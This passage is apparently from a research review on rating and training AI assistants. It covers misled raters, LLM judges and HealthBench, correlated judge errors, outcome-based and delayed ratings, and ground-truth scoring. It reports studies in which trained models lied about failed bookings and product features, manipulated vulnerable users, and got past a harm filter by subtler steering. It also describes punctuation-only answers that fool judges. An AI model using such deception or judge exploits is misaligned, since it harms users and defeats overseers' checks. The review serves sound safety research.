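The reading task offers some support for giving raters more time. Its correct answers came from people who had read the passages without a time limit, so careful readers can presumably work them out. But those readers had no AI argument to mislead them. The judgements behind the task-specific reward also came from people with no time limit, and the model trained on that reward still misled later raters. It may have exploited those people's mistakes, or the reward model's mistakes in predicting their judgements.

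The programming raters had the expertise to write and run code, but they still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. More experienced programmers might have done better. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with an incentive to be accurate. The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment fitted that description fairly well, so screening and bonuses are not enough under a tight time limit.

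Access to sources helps only if raters consult them. The reading raters had the passage, and Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers could search the web, but their flat fee gave them little reason to. Software could do some of the checking. A text search would quickly expose an invented quotation, but not a real one taken out of context.

Wen and colleagues tested one way to detect misleading outputs without relying on human judgement. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise wrong programs. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but did little better than chance on the model that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF. A method that detects deliberately introduced errors may therefore miss those that arise from ordinary training.

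The same caution applies to *critiques*, in which an AI model lists possible flaws in an output for the rater to check. Suppose that raters accept 65 of 100 wrong answers. If the model identifies a real flaw in 60% of those 65, and raters believe it 80% of the time, they will reject another 31 and accept only 34. But the model may also invent flaws in good answers. If it does so for 30% of them, and raters believe it half the time, they will wrongly reject about 15 of every 100 good answers they would have accepted. A fair test must count both kinds of mistake. Wen and colleagues credit Saunders and colleagues (2022) with testing critiques on subtle, misleading errors, but found that most research on AI help for raters had not tested it on such errors.

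In *debate*, two models argue for different answers and the rater decides between them. The raters in the reading task heard only one side. An opponent could have pointed out that the statistics were invented. Supporters of debate hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. Wen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions, and a 2024 study that found more truthful answers when the debaters were more persuasive.

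*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) partly supports the hope that debate favors the correct answer, because its AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for positions that matched their earlier views. But it used subjective questions, so it does not show whether debate helps a judge reject a wrong answer. An earlier view can also be mistaken, and the more persuasive debater would then be arguing for the wrong side. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concerns training on AI feedback, not human raters.

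A more direct comparison would mix correct answers with wrong ones that raters accepted after RLHF. New raters would be randomly assigned to judge them with no aid, with more time, with a critique or after a debate. The false positive rate would show how well raters caught misleading answers with each aid, and the share of correct answers they rejected would show whether the aid also made them too skeptical.

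## AI models as outside raters

In the reading task, raters had three minutes for a long passage and accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. An AI judge can read the same passage in seconds, and a firm can afford to have it read every conversation. The judge also gives its own verdict, unlike an AI critique, which leaves the verdict to a person.

### How an AI judge produces a score

An AI judge is a language model with instructions for rating. The firm gives it a transcript, and software turns its short reply into a score. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes three formats. In *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. In *direct assessment*, it rates a single answer on a scale. In *rubric-based evaluation*, it checks an answer against a scoring guide, often one item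 at a time, and marks each item met or not met. A guide for the tenant's question might award five points for telling her to check her local law and deduct eight for telling her to withhold rent without checking.

Like a human outsider, an AI judge has no personal stake in the answer. It is also cheap enough to do more grading than people could do by hand. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to check Google's AI-written answers to health questions against 41,180 criteria. AI verdicts are fairly but not perfectly repeatable. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), 7.3% of verdicts changed when a model graded the same answers twice on identical criteria.

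But the judge was probably trained on much of the same text as the assistant, so both may make the same mistake about tenancy law.

A scoring guide can supply knowledge that the judge lacks or would not think to apply. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), scores from an AI judge given criteria for each case correlated at 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary AI judge. Only two physicians took part, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

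### HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, uses this method on a large scale. Physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 realistic conversations, and GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets each one. A criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections earns 7 points in one case, and recommending doubling the warfarin dose after a missed one loses 8 in another.

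score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available

Suppose a guide gives 7 points for a correct statement, 5 for meeting a second criterion, and −8 for a dangerous recommendation. An answer that contains both the correct statement and the dangerous recommendation, but misses the second criterion, scores (7 − 8) / 12, or about −0.08.

OpenAI checked the grader against physicians who had judged whether answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 judgements from this check and found that the physicians, usually two per case, disagreed in 22.5% of cases. OpenAI reported a macro-F1 score of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria. A perfect grader would score 1, and random guessing about 0.46 on this data. Agnoli and colleagues repeated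 the check on 3,000 examples and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1, against 0.681 for physicians compared with one another.

GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with a physician about as well as another physician did. That is a modest standard, because physicians often disagree with each other. The check also covered only 34 widely used criteria, while most of HealthBench's criteria are specific to one conversation.

Hisada and colleagues provide some evidence on specific criteria. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan and had physicians settle 997 verdicts on one model's answers through discussion. Nine AI graders scored between 0.80 and 0.85 against these verdicts on a similar measure, while individual physicians scored 0.76 against each other. The comparison favors the AI graders, because the discussion had already removed some of the physicians' mistakes from the verdicts.

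Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Telling raters more about the recipient's circumstances might reduce disagreement, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of its variation.

An AI judge that follows its scoring guide perfectly will reproduce the guide's mistakes. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench criteria. Some criteria deducted points for correct first aid, and one guide both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medicine. Other criteria were right only in their country of origin. An answer about chest pain scored 0.51 under criteria translated from a Brazilian case, partly because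 it gave Japan's ambulance number instead of Brazil's, and 0.84 after physicians adapted the criteria.

Guides are most useful for catching errors that their writers expect. Agnoli and colleagues found that where physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of Google's answers contained it. Many recipients would not recognise such a claim as wrong. But a harmful claim that no physician had anticipated might not lower an answer's score.

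### Preferences and exploits

AI judges often rate their own outputs differently from other models' outputs. In *UDA* (2025), judges' scores for their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above other judges' scores for the same answers. This gap alone does not prove bias, because the other judges could be wrong. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three further AI models as a reference to try to separate bias from quality, but those models may also be biased.

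Pombal and colleagues avoided this problem with programming tests that a computer could check. They asked 12 judges whether programs passed each test, then measured how often each judge said a program had passed a test it had failed. GPT-5's false positive rate was about 20 times as high for its own programs as for those by unrelated models. GPT-5 judged 97% of tests correctly overall, so the ratio describes a small number of errors. Its own programs might also have been harder to judge, but when programs were compared within four difficulty groups, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of them and zero in the easiest. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the overall ratio was 1.8.

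After adjusting for general leniency, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100 on HealthBench. The smallest Gemma model gave itself nearly 11, while the Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves. The researchers used a majority vote of five AI judges as the reference, which would hide any bias that most of the judges shared. In a separate test of instruction-following, self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparisons than with scoring guides. A firm can reduce the problem by not letting a model judge work by models from its own family, but it may have to use a less accurate judge.

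According to *UDA*, some judges also favour whichever answer comes first or last. Pombal and colleagues ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. This removes the advantage of position but leaves some pairs without a winner.

Length is harder to deal with because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related to output length, and *Beyond the Surface* limited answer length to reduce the influence of length. A strict limit would also remove useful detail, so a firm would do better to compare answers of similar length or test whether adding sentences with no new information raises the score.

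Some weaknesses are specific to AI judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges with ten nearly empty responses that could not be correct. GPT-4o accepted responses made only of punctuation, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time. Judges trained to reject such responses accepted almost none. A firm can screen out empty answers with ordinary software, but a model in training may find another phrase that fools the judge.

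### Why ten judges may add little

A panel of judges can outvote one judge's random errors, such as verdicts that change when that judge grades the same answer again, but not errors that the judges share.

Suppose an assistant has given 100 wrong answers, and each of ten judges accepts 30 of them. The panel accepts an answer if at least six judges do. If the judges make their mistakes independently, six of them will rarely accept the same wrong answer. Now suppose 25 of the wrong answers repeat a popular misconception that all ten judges believe. Each judge accepts those 25, so the panel does too. Each judge also accepts about 5 of the remaining 75, independently of the other judges.

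| Who decides (invented example) | Wrong answers accepted out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One judge | 30 |
| Ten judges with independent errors | About 5 |
| Ten judges who share a misconception | 25 |

Adding another 90 judges with the same misconception would still leave 25. Researchers summarise this loss with the *effective number of judges*:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In the misconception example, ρ is 0.78, so the ten judges are worth 1.25 independent ones.

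Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated the errors of nine models from seven families were. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, slightly more than the best single judge at 71.8%. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

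*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that better judges can share more of their errors. It compared several panels of judges on the same 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five smaller open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
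| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five smaller ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from different companies, but their errors were still not independent. Some of their shared "errors" could be mistakes in the answer key, which would matter most for judges that are otherwise nearly always right. A firm should not simply maximise the effective number, because the mixed panel in the table was the most independent but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models.

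Correlation between judges can also make a small difference between two assistants look certain. If ten judges each assess 100 pairs of answers, an analyst might mistakenly treat their 1,000 votes as independent. Hossain and colleagues simulated this mistake with RewardBench data. In one category, the test that treated votes as independent found a significant difference in 28% of samples where a test that counted each pair once did not. In two other categories, this happened in at most 2% of samples.

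An error that the judges share with the assistant is worse for training than one they share only with each other, because the assistant already produces the answers they wrongly accept. In the invented example, training on the panel's verdicts would reward answers that repeat the popular misconception. If those answers rose from 25% to 60% of all wrong answers, the panel's false positive rate would also rise to 60%, even if the judges stayed the same.

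### Filtering recipients' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI judge could make recipients' ratings safe to train on. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model using the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, in place of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They then repeated the process with the model's new replies.

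Researchers set up four kinds of conversation in which a harmful reply could please the user. In one, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error the user could not see. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

| Conversation | Behaviour learned from users' ratings |
|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Encouraging drug use, gambling or theft |
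| Booking a ticket | Claiming that a failed booking had worked, or talking the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something risky | Leaving out the harm it could do |
| Political questions | Agreeing strongly with the user, even on extreme views |

At first, every simulated user would reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy-style conversations so that only some users, the vulnerable ones, would do so. The model saw notes about each user, which might describe a vulnerable user as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the others appropriate advice.

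The model also learned to tell vulnerable users apart when the notes didn't mention gullibility and the only difference was that vulnerable users, who made up half the total, liked red instead of blue. In another version, the two groups began with identical messages and no distinguishing notes, so the model had to rely on what users said later. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

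When only 2% of users were vulnerable, standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model. A firm's average ratings could also fail to reveal the harm. An outside judge who read the affected conversations might notice it, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini veto conversations it judged harmful before training. They tried giving it general instructions, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them.

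The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none worked reliably. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by questioning whether they should travel given the weather. The judge had access to the booking error and to the information that the user couldn't see it. Its instructions also gave hiding errors as an example of deception, yet it often let these subtler replies through. It also missed much of the manipulation in the advice about risky activities.

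In the therapy-style and political conversations, the judge removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. A likely reason is that the judge only removed conversations, while users' ratings still ranked the rest. If users prefer the most encouraging replies that pass the judge's filter, each round of training moves the model closer to replies the judge would reject, and the model may produce such replies in new conversations.

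These experiments show that filtering can fail, but they don't measure how often it would fail in a real product. The users were simulated, the booking system nearly always returned an error, and both the assistant and the judge were small models. Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to measure most of the harmful behaviour, so any harm it missed could have made the filtered models look safer than they were. A stronger judge might do better, but published retests of the filter are hard to find. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) discusses a related problem, in which a third party sets the assistant's goal and the assistant may exploit a weakness that the user has disclosed. It cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2026) in which participants rated GPT-4o advisers as helpful even though the advisers' hidden objective made participants far more likely to choose a worse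 option.

One advantage of outside raters is that an assistant usually has no information about the person who will rate it, so it cannot adapt its reply to that person's weaknesses as it can with a recipient. Williams and colleagues expect training to find only tricks that work on outside raters on average. But a firm that uses the same AI judge for every conversation effectively has a single rater, and a model trained on that judge's ratings has thousands of chances to learn the judge's weaknesses.

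## Rating after the outcome is known

The simulated users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues rated each conversation before they could find out that a booking had failed or a risky plan had gone wrong. A firm could still have recipients do the rating, but ask them later. Instead of relying on the tenant's thumbs-up that evening, the firm would ask for her rating a month later, when she knows whether her landlord accepted the deduction.

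### Forecasts and observations

A month later, the tenant has her landlord's reply, so she no longer has to guess how he will react. The assistant's two confidently stated reasons may still impress her, but they can't change what he wrote.

Liang and colleagues compare the foresight value behind an immediate rating with a *hindsight value*. Both are averages over the states that the world might be in, but they use different probabilities:

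foresight value = sum of b(s) × U(s) over all states s

hindsight value = sum of p(s) × U(s) over all states s

U(s) is what the recipient's decision is worth to her if the world is in state s. The probability b(s) is the one she assigns to s at the end of the conversation, so the assistant can influence it. The probability p(s) comes from a source that has not seen the conversation. After a real delay, nobody needs p(s), because the recipient can observe what happened.

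Suppose the shopper who wants an 8K television values a set with 8K at 1, a set without it at −1, and buying nothing at 0. One set in the shop has a 10% chance of being 8K.

| Assistant's answer (invented example) | Her belief that the set is 8K | Her decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it has 8K" | 95% | Buys it | 0.90 | −0.80 |
| "Probably not" | 10% | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

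Training on immediate ratings would reward the false answer, and training on delayed ratings would reward the honest one.

How long to wait depends on how quickly the consequences arrive. Liang and colleagues give a limit on what an early rating can miss. They assume that a benefit counts for less the later it comes, by a factor γ per step. If raters have seen the consequences up to step N, the difference they observe between two assistants can be wrong by at most

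γ^(N+1) × (best − worst) / (1 − γ)

where "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest benefits possible in one step. With weekly steps and γ = 0.9, a rating at week 4 could miss up to 59% of the largest possible difference, and one at week 26 up to 6%. These are worst cases. A shopper can learn most of what matters about a television on the day it arrives, while a tenant whose lease runs until next summer may have to wait until then. The limit also assumes that raters see each consequence and judge it correctly, which later parts of this section question.

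### Simulating the outcome

Waiting is slow, and letting real people suffer the results of bad advice to collect training data is hard to justify. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcome, in a method they call *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*. It has four steps:

1. A language model plays a customer with one firm requirement, such as 8K, who asks a shop's assistant about three products. The assistant can see a table of their features, but the customer can't.
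2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A *world model*, which is a language model used to predict consequences, supplies the outcome, for example that the television doesn't have 8K.
4. The customer, now aware of the outcome, compares the shop's service with that of a second shop and picks the better one.

The researchers trained the assistant to produce the kind of service that customers picked. For comparison, they trained other assistants on choices that customers made without step 3. They built similar tests for restaurants and online courses, and collected 10,000 comparisons for training in each setting. The assistants were small Llama models, and a larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and served as the world model.

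The world model will sometimes be wrong, but its mistakes need not reward deception if it is never shown the assistant's answer. Suppose it gives the television in the example a 30% chance of being 8K, when the true figure is 10%. The purchase then scores −0.40 instead of −0.80, which is still worse than buying nothing. More false claims from the assistant about the screen would not change the 30%, but they might persuade an evaluator who had to predict the outcome from them.

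This protection is incomplete. If the world model put the chance above 50%, buying the set would score better than buying nothing, and training would reward whatever got the customer to buy it, including a lie. Hiding the conversation from the world model stops the assistant from creating errors in the forecast, but the assistant can still steer people towards products the model already overrates. The customer in step 4 also remembers the conversation, so the assistant's charm can still affect the comparison.

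The simulations nevertheless produced a large difference. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 assistant in the shopping test. Real benefit is −1 if the customer buys a product that fails the requirement and 0 if they buy nothing. If the product meets the requirement, the benefit is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

| Basis of the customers' choices in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Real benefit (−1 to 1) |
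|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Outcome from Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Outcome from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A firm that looked only at satisfaction would choose the first assistant, although it left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. The assistant often lied by telling customers that the product had a feature the table did not specify.

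The last row is encouraging because a weaker world model left the customer only slightly worse off. But it is a poor test of the shared errors that affected panels of AI judges, because the products were invented and neither model could have learned a popular misconception about them in training. In the tenant's case, the assistant and its world model might be wrong about the law in the same way, and the simulated landlord would then accept the deduction.

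Training in the simulated shop also affected the model's answers on other tasks. Liang and colleagues used a benchmark that measures how much a model's answers shift when the user's stated preference changes. The shift was 0.685 for the original Llama 3 model, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings, and 0.667 after training with simulated outcomes. These changes are small but in the expected directions. The same benchmark's average score for avoiding made-up content rose more clearly, from 0.44 to 0.50, after training with simulated outcomes, and was 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

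### Human shoppers before and after the outcome

Simulated customers may not react as people do, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 participants. For each of 10 shopping scenarios, they randomly assigned 10 people to an assistant trained on immediate ratings and 10 to one trained with simulated outcomes. Participants received a requirement, questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

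| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they rated the deceptive assistant, which gave worse help, 0.05 points higher than the other one. Afterwards, they rated it 1.06 points lower. With about 100 people per assistant, a gap of 0.05 is well within chance, so the first ratings amount to a tie and wouldn't help a firm choose between the two. In the simulations, by contrast, the assistant trained on immediate ratings earned far higher satisfaction. The deceptive assistant in this experiment got ordinary ratings, rather than unusually high ones, for help that deserved low ratings.

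Among people who used the assistant trained with simulated outcomes, those who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have gained more. The researchers found no significant relationship for the other assistant. This fits the explanation based on forecasts, since a shopper with accurate information can predict fairly well whether she will be happy with her purchase.

The shop was highly artificial. Participants could ask only about the required feature or the price, and the assistant's replies were written in advance. They spent no money and had no use for the television. The typical participant finished the study in under five minutes, so the second rating came almost immediately after the first. The experiment therefore tests the effect of learning the outcome, not the effect of time passing.

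Some of the agreement between the second rating and real benefit also came from the study's design. Buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, and the researchers' measure of benefit depends mostly on that fact. The measure also depends on price, but buyers did not learn whether another suitable product was cheaper, so their second rating was less informed about price. People who bought nothing learned nothing new, even if the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase.

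An assistant can exploit this gap. In one simulation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with simulated outcomes told the customer that only the $950 model met the requirement, and the customer bought it. The racks did adjust, so nothing in the outcome showed the customer that they had paid $180 too much. Liang and colleagues attribute this failure to *partial hindsight*, in which the rater learns only what happened after the choice they made. They also tested *oracle hindsight*, in which the rater learns everything relevant, and found that it narrowed the gap between satisfaction and real benefit. A real tenant can't have oracle hindsight because she never finds out what would have happened if she had asked the council for help instead of withholding rent.

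### Follow-ups after real delays

Two trials followed people for weeks after an AI model gave them personal advice. Neither was designed to test delayed ratings, but both show something about what such ratings would measure. *Tailored to you* (2026), a long-term study of personalised assistants, builds on both trials.

The first study comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed any advice and how they were doing.

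About 76% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice. A follow-up can therefore reach many people who acted on the advice, but about a quarter, like the shoppers who bought nothing, had no result to judge.

Participants who had followed the advice rated its value about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who had not. The difference was nearly the same for personal advice (1.00 points) as for the control group's suggestions about hobbies (0.98), so a firm could not treat it as proof that the personal advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change something may both follow advice and feel better afterwards. Some participants may also have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

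Delayed ratings have an attribution problem. During the three weeks, participants also slept, worked, saw friends and perhaps changed jobs, all of which could affect how they felt about the advice. If a firm waits longer, its ratings capture more of the advice's consequences but also more of these unrelated influences. Without the control group, the one-point difference would have looked like a benefit of personal advice.

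The trial shows only that participants rated advice about a personal problem no more valuable than suggestions about a pastime. It doesn't show that the advice was worthless, because the control group's hobby chats also contained suggestions, which 59.5% of that group reported following. The trial also used an extra filter that replaced potentially harmful answers before participants saw them, so it provides little evidence about how people rate bad advice after experiencing its consequences.

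The timing of the measurement changed one result. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, but at follow-up the difference was no longer detectable. A firm that judged the conversations by users' mood at the end would have favoured the ones about hobbies.

In the second trial, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI at all. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about possibly unwise choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical approval could do harm. A second pass through the model removed any approving language from the neutral version's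 replies. The conflict experiments by Cheng and colleagues had lacked this neutral comparison.

Participants found the sycophantic assistant more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after talking to it, and intended more strongly to act on its advice. These differences persisted across sessions over the three weeks, and participants felt increasingly understood.

Yet people with the sycophantic assistant became less satisfied with their real social lives, rating their interactions with other people 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues' analysis suggests that an assistant that understands a person without effort makes friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. The difference is small, and the researchers preregistered this measure as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

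Asking these participants to rate the assistant later might not have revealed the harm. Researchers can detect a difference of 0.19 points only by comparing hundreds of people in each group. Someone whose sister seems a little less sympathetic than she did last month has no reason to blame a chatbot, and may be more grateful for the chatbot as a result. To detect such an effect, a firm has to assign assistants at random and measure the outcome itself, rather than rely on recipients to identify the cause.

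### Good advice that ends badly

A recipient who does connect the outcome with the advice may give the outcome too much weight, because it doesn't always match the quality of the advice. The tenant could get legally correct advice and still lose her lease because her landlord is vindictive. Wrong advice could also turn out well for her because he dislikes arguments.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people can judge a decision separately from its outcome. Twenty students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to perform a heart operation that would probably extend a man's life but kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.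 Across all matched cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70. The students who were asked whether outcomes should count thought they should not.

Each student saw both versions of a case, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one version, as a recipient of advice would. The effect was larger, with the doctor's decision scoring 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Most of these participants thought the outcome should count, but the effect also appeared among those who thought it should not.

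*Hindsight bias* can make matters worse. Baron and Hershey describe earlier work by Fischhoff in which people who knew how a story ended overestimated how likely that ending would have seemed to others. A tenant who has lost her lease may feel that any competent adviser would have predicted it.

Still, outcome bias is a weaker objection to delayed ratings than it first seems. Both experiments gave participants all the information that the decision-maker had, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from the outcome. Recipients of AI advice rarely have all the information that the assistant had. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are fair evidence when the decision-maker knew things that the judge doesn't, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. The television shopper couldn't see the product table, so the arrival of the wrong set was good evidence that the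 assistant had misled her.

Luck also matters less when a firm compares versions of an assistant instead of judging single conversations. If the firm assigns users to versions at random, bad luck should affect both about equally. But this requires a larger sample. If one version's advice ends well 80% of the time and the other's 70%, the firm would need to learn the outcomes of roughly 290 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

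Average ratings do little to reveal rare disasters. If raters always gave the scores from the heart experiment, a doctor whose operations killed 8% of patients would average 1.70, and one whose operations killed 16% would average 1.59. Doubling the death rate would lower the average by only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. A firm therefore needs to look at the worst outcomes separately.

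Training on outcomes might also make an assistant too cautious, because a recipient who acts on advice and fails can see the failure, while one who is talked out of a good opportunity usually sees nothing to complain about. Baron and Hershey found that people judging gambles took the rejected option into account when they learned how it had turned out, but someone advised against applying for a job seldom learns whether she would have got it.

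### Recipients who do not answer

A delayed rating requires the recipient to come back, and those who were let down may be less willing to. Suppose 1,000 people took an assistant's advice and 700 are satisfied with the result. If 60% of the satisfied and 30% of the dissatisfied answer the firm's request for a rating, the firm will receive 420 good ratings and 90 bad ones, and satisfaction will appear to be 82% instead of 70%.

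The firm can't see this error in the replies, but it can work out how bad the error might be. With r for the share of people who answered and a for the share of those who are satisfied, the true share of satisfied people must lie between

r × a and r × a + (1 − r)

In the example, 51% answered, so the true satisfaction rate could be from 42% to 91%. If 95% had answered and 82% of them were again satisfied, the range would be 78% to 83%.

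Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants, and Ibrahim and colleagues kept about 84% of those who used an assistant. Both studies recruited from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and the three-week study added a $10 bonus for finishing. Users of a commercial assistant have less reason to reply. In the first Penda Health study, fewer than four in ten patients answered a phone call about their recovery, so the share of all patients who recovered could fall anywhere in a range more than 60 percentage points wide.

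Researchers often check that dropout was similar in every group, as it was in both trials. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because equal numbers of people can leave for different reasons. A neutral assistant might lose people who are bored, while a sycophantic one loses people who have fallen out with a friend and no longer want to talk about it. Ibrahim and colleagues handled missing answers by assuming that participants' recorded information could account for who dropped out, but no test of that information can confirm the assumption.

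A firm can narrow the range by paying a small random group to respond and reminding them several times, instead of sending one message to everyone. In the example, the firm would learn more about satisfaction by contacting 100 people and hearing from 95 than it did from the 510 volunteers. With 100 people, chance alone could shift the result by about nine points either way. Simulated customers always answer, which is one practical advantage of Liang and colleagues' method.

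### Outcomes that recipients never discover

In the shopping experiment, ratings of the deceptive assistant fell because the researchers told buyers whether the product met their requirement. Outside an experiment, the shopper might watch her new television for years without checking its resolution. Waiting a month to collect her rating would then not help, because she would give the same high rating as she did in the shop.

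In the three-week study of sycophancy, time alone did not lower participants' opinion of the assistant's helpfulness. They used it repeatedly and had many chances to notice the results of its earlier advice, but nobody gave them independent information about whether that advice had been good. Similarly, the Claude users who had apparently adopted a false belief still rated the assistant favourably.

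Some false beliefs survive outcomes that should correct them. If the assistant has persuaded someone that her colleagues are plotting against her, she may take their alarm at her accusation as proof. She may also ask the assistant what their reaction means. The assistant would then be interpreting the evidence she will use to judge it. A firm could reduce this influence by asking for the delayed rating outside the product, before the recipient discusses the outcome with the assistant.

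The firm could also supply the missing fact, as the researchers did in the shop. Before asking the tenant for a second rating, it would send her a housing lawyer's short note on whether her local law allows the deduction. She could then correct her rating even if her landlord had given in without comment. But the firm would have to pay someone to look up the law, and for many kinds of advice nobody could write such a note.

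## Scoring against correct answers and measured results

The housing lawyer's note could help the tenant correct her rating, or it could replace the rating. A firm that knows the law can mark the assistant's answer right or wrong without asking whether anyone liked it, so charm and confident wording can't raise the mark. But the note may be wrong, and for other kinds of help an assistant may be able to earn a good mark without doing the job.

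### Four kinds of ground truth

| Kind | Example | Who establishes it | How the assistant might still affect the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | A lawyer's note on whether the tenant may deduct the repair | An expert or official source | It may have met the answer in training |
| Tests that run code | A check that a program adds up late fees correctly | Programmers | Its program may pass the checks and still be wrong |
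| Measured result | The time a piece of work takes | A clock or other record, which the recipient may keep | It may change what work people do or how they record it |
| Agreed expert judgement | Two specialists' joint verdict on whether a program protects patients' data | The specialists, first separately and then together | It may sway specialists who read its answer before reaching their own |

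A firm that scores an assistant against an answer key or an agreed judgement can prevent most influence by settling the answer before anyone sees the assistant's output. But the assistant is supposed to affect measured results, so the firm has to find a result that improves only when the help is good, which is difficult. Some studies of AI help for programmers have counted lines of code or completed tasks. An assistant can raise the line count by writing longer code and the task count by splitting one task into several.

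### Estimated and measured speed-ups

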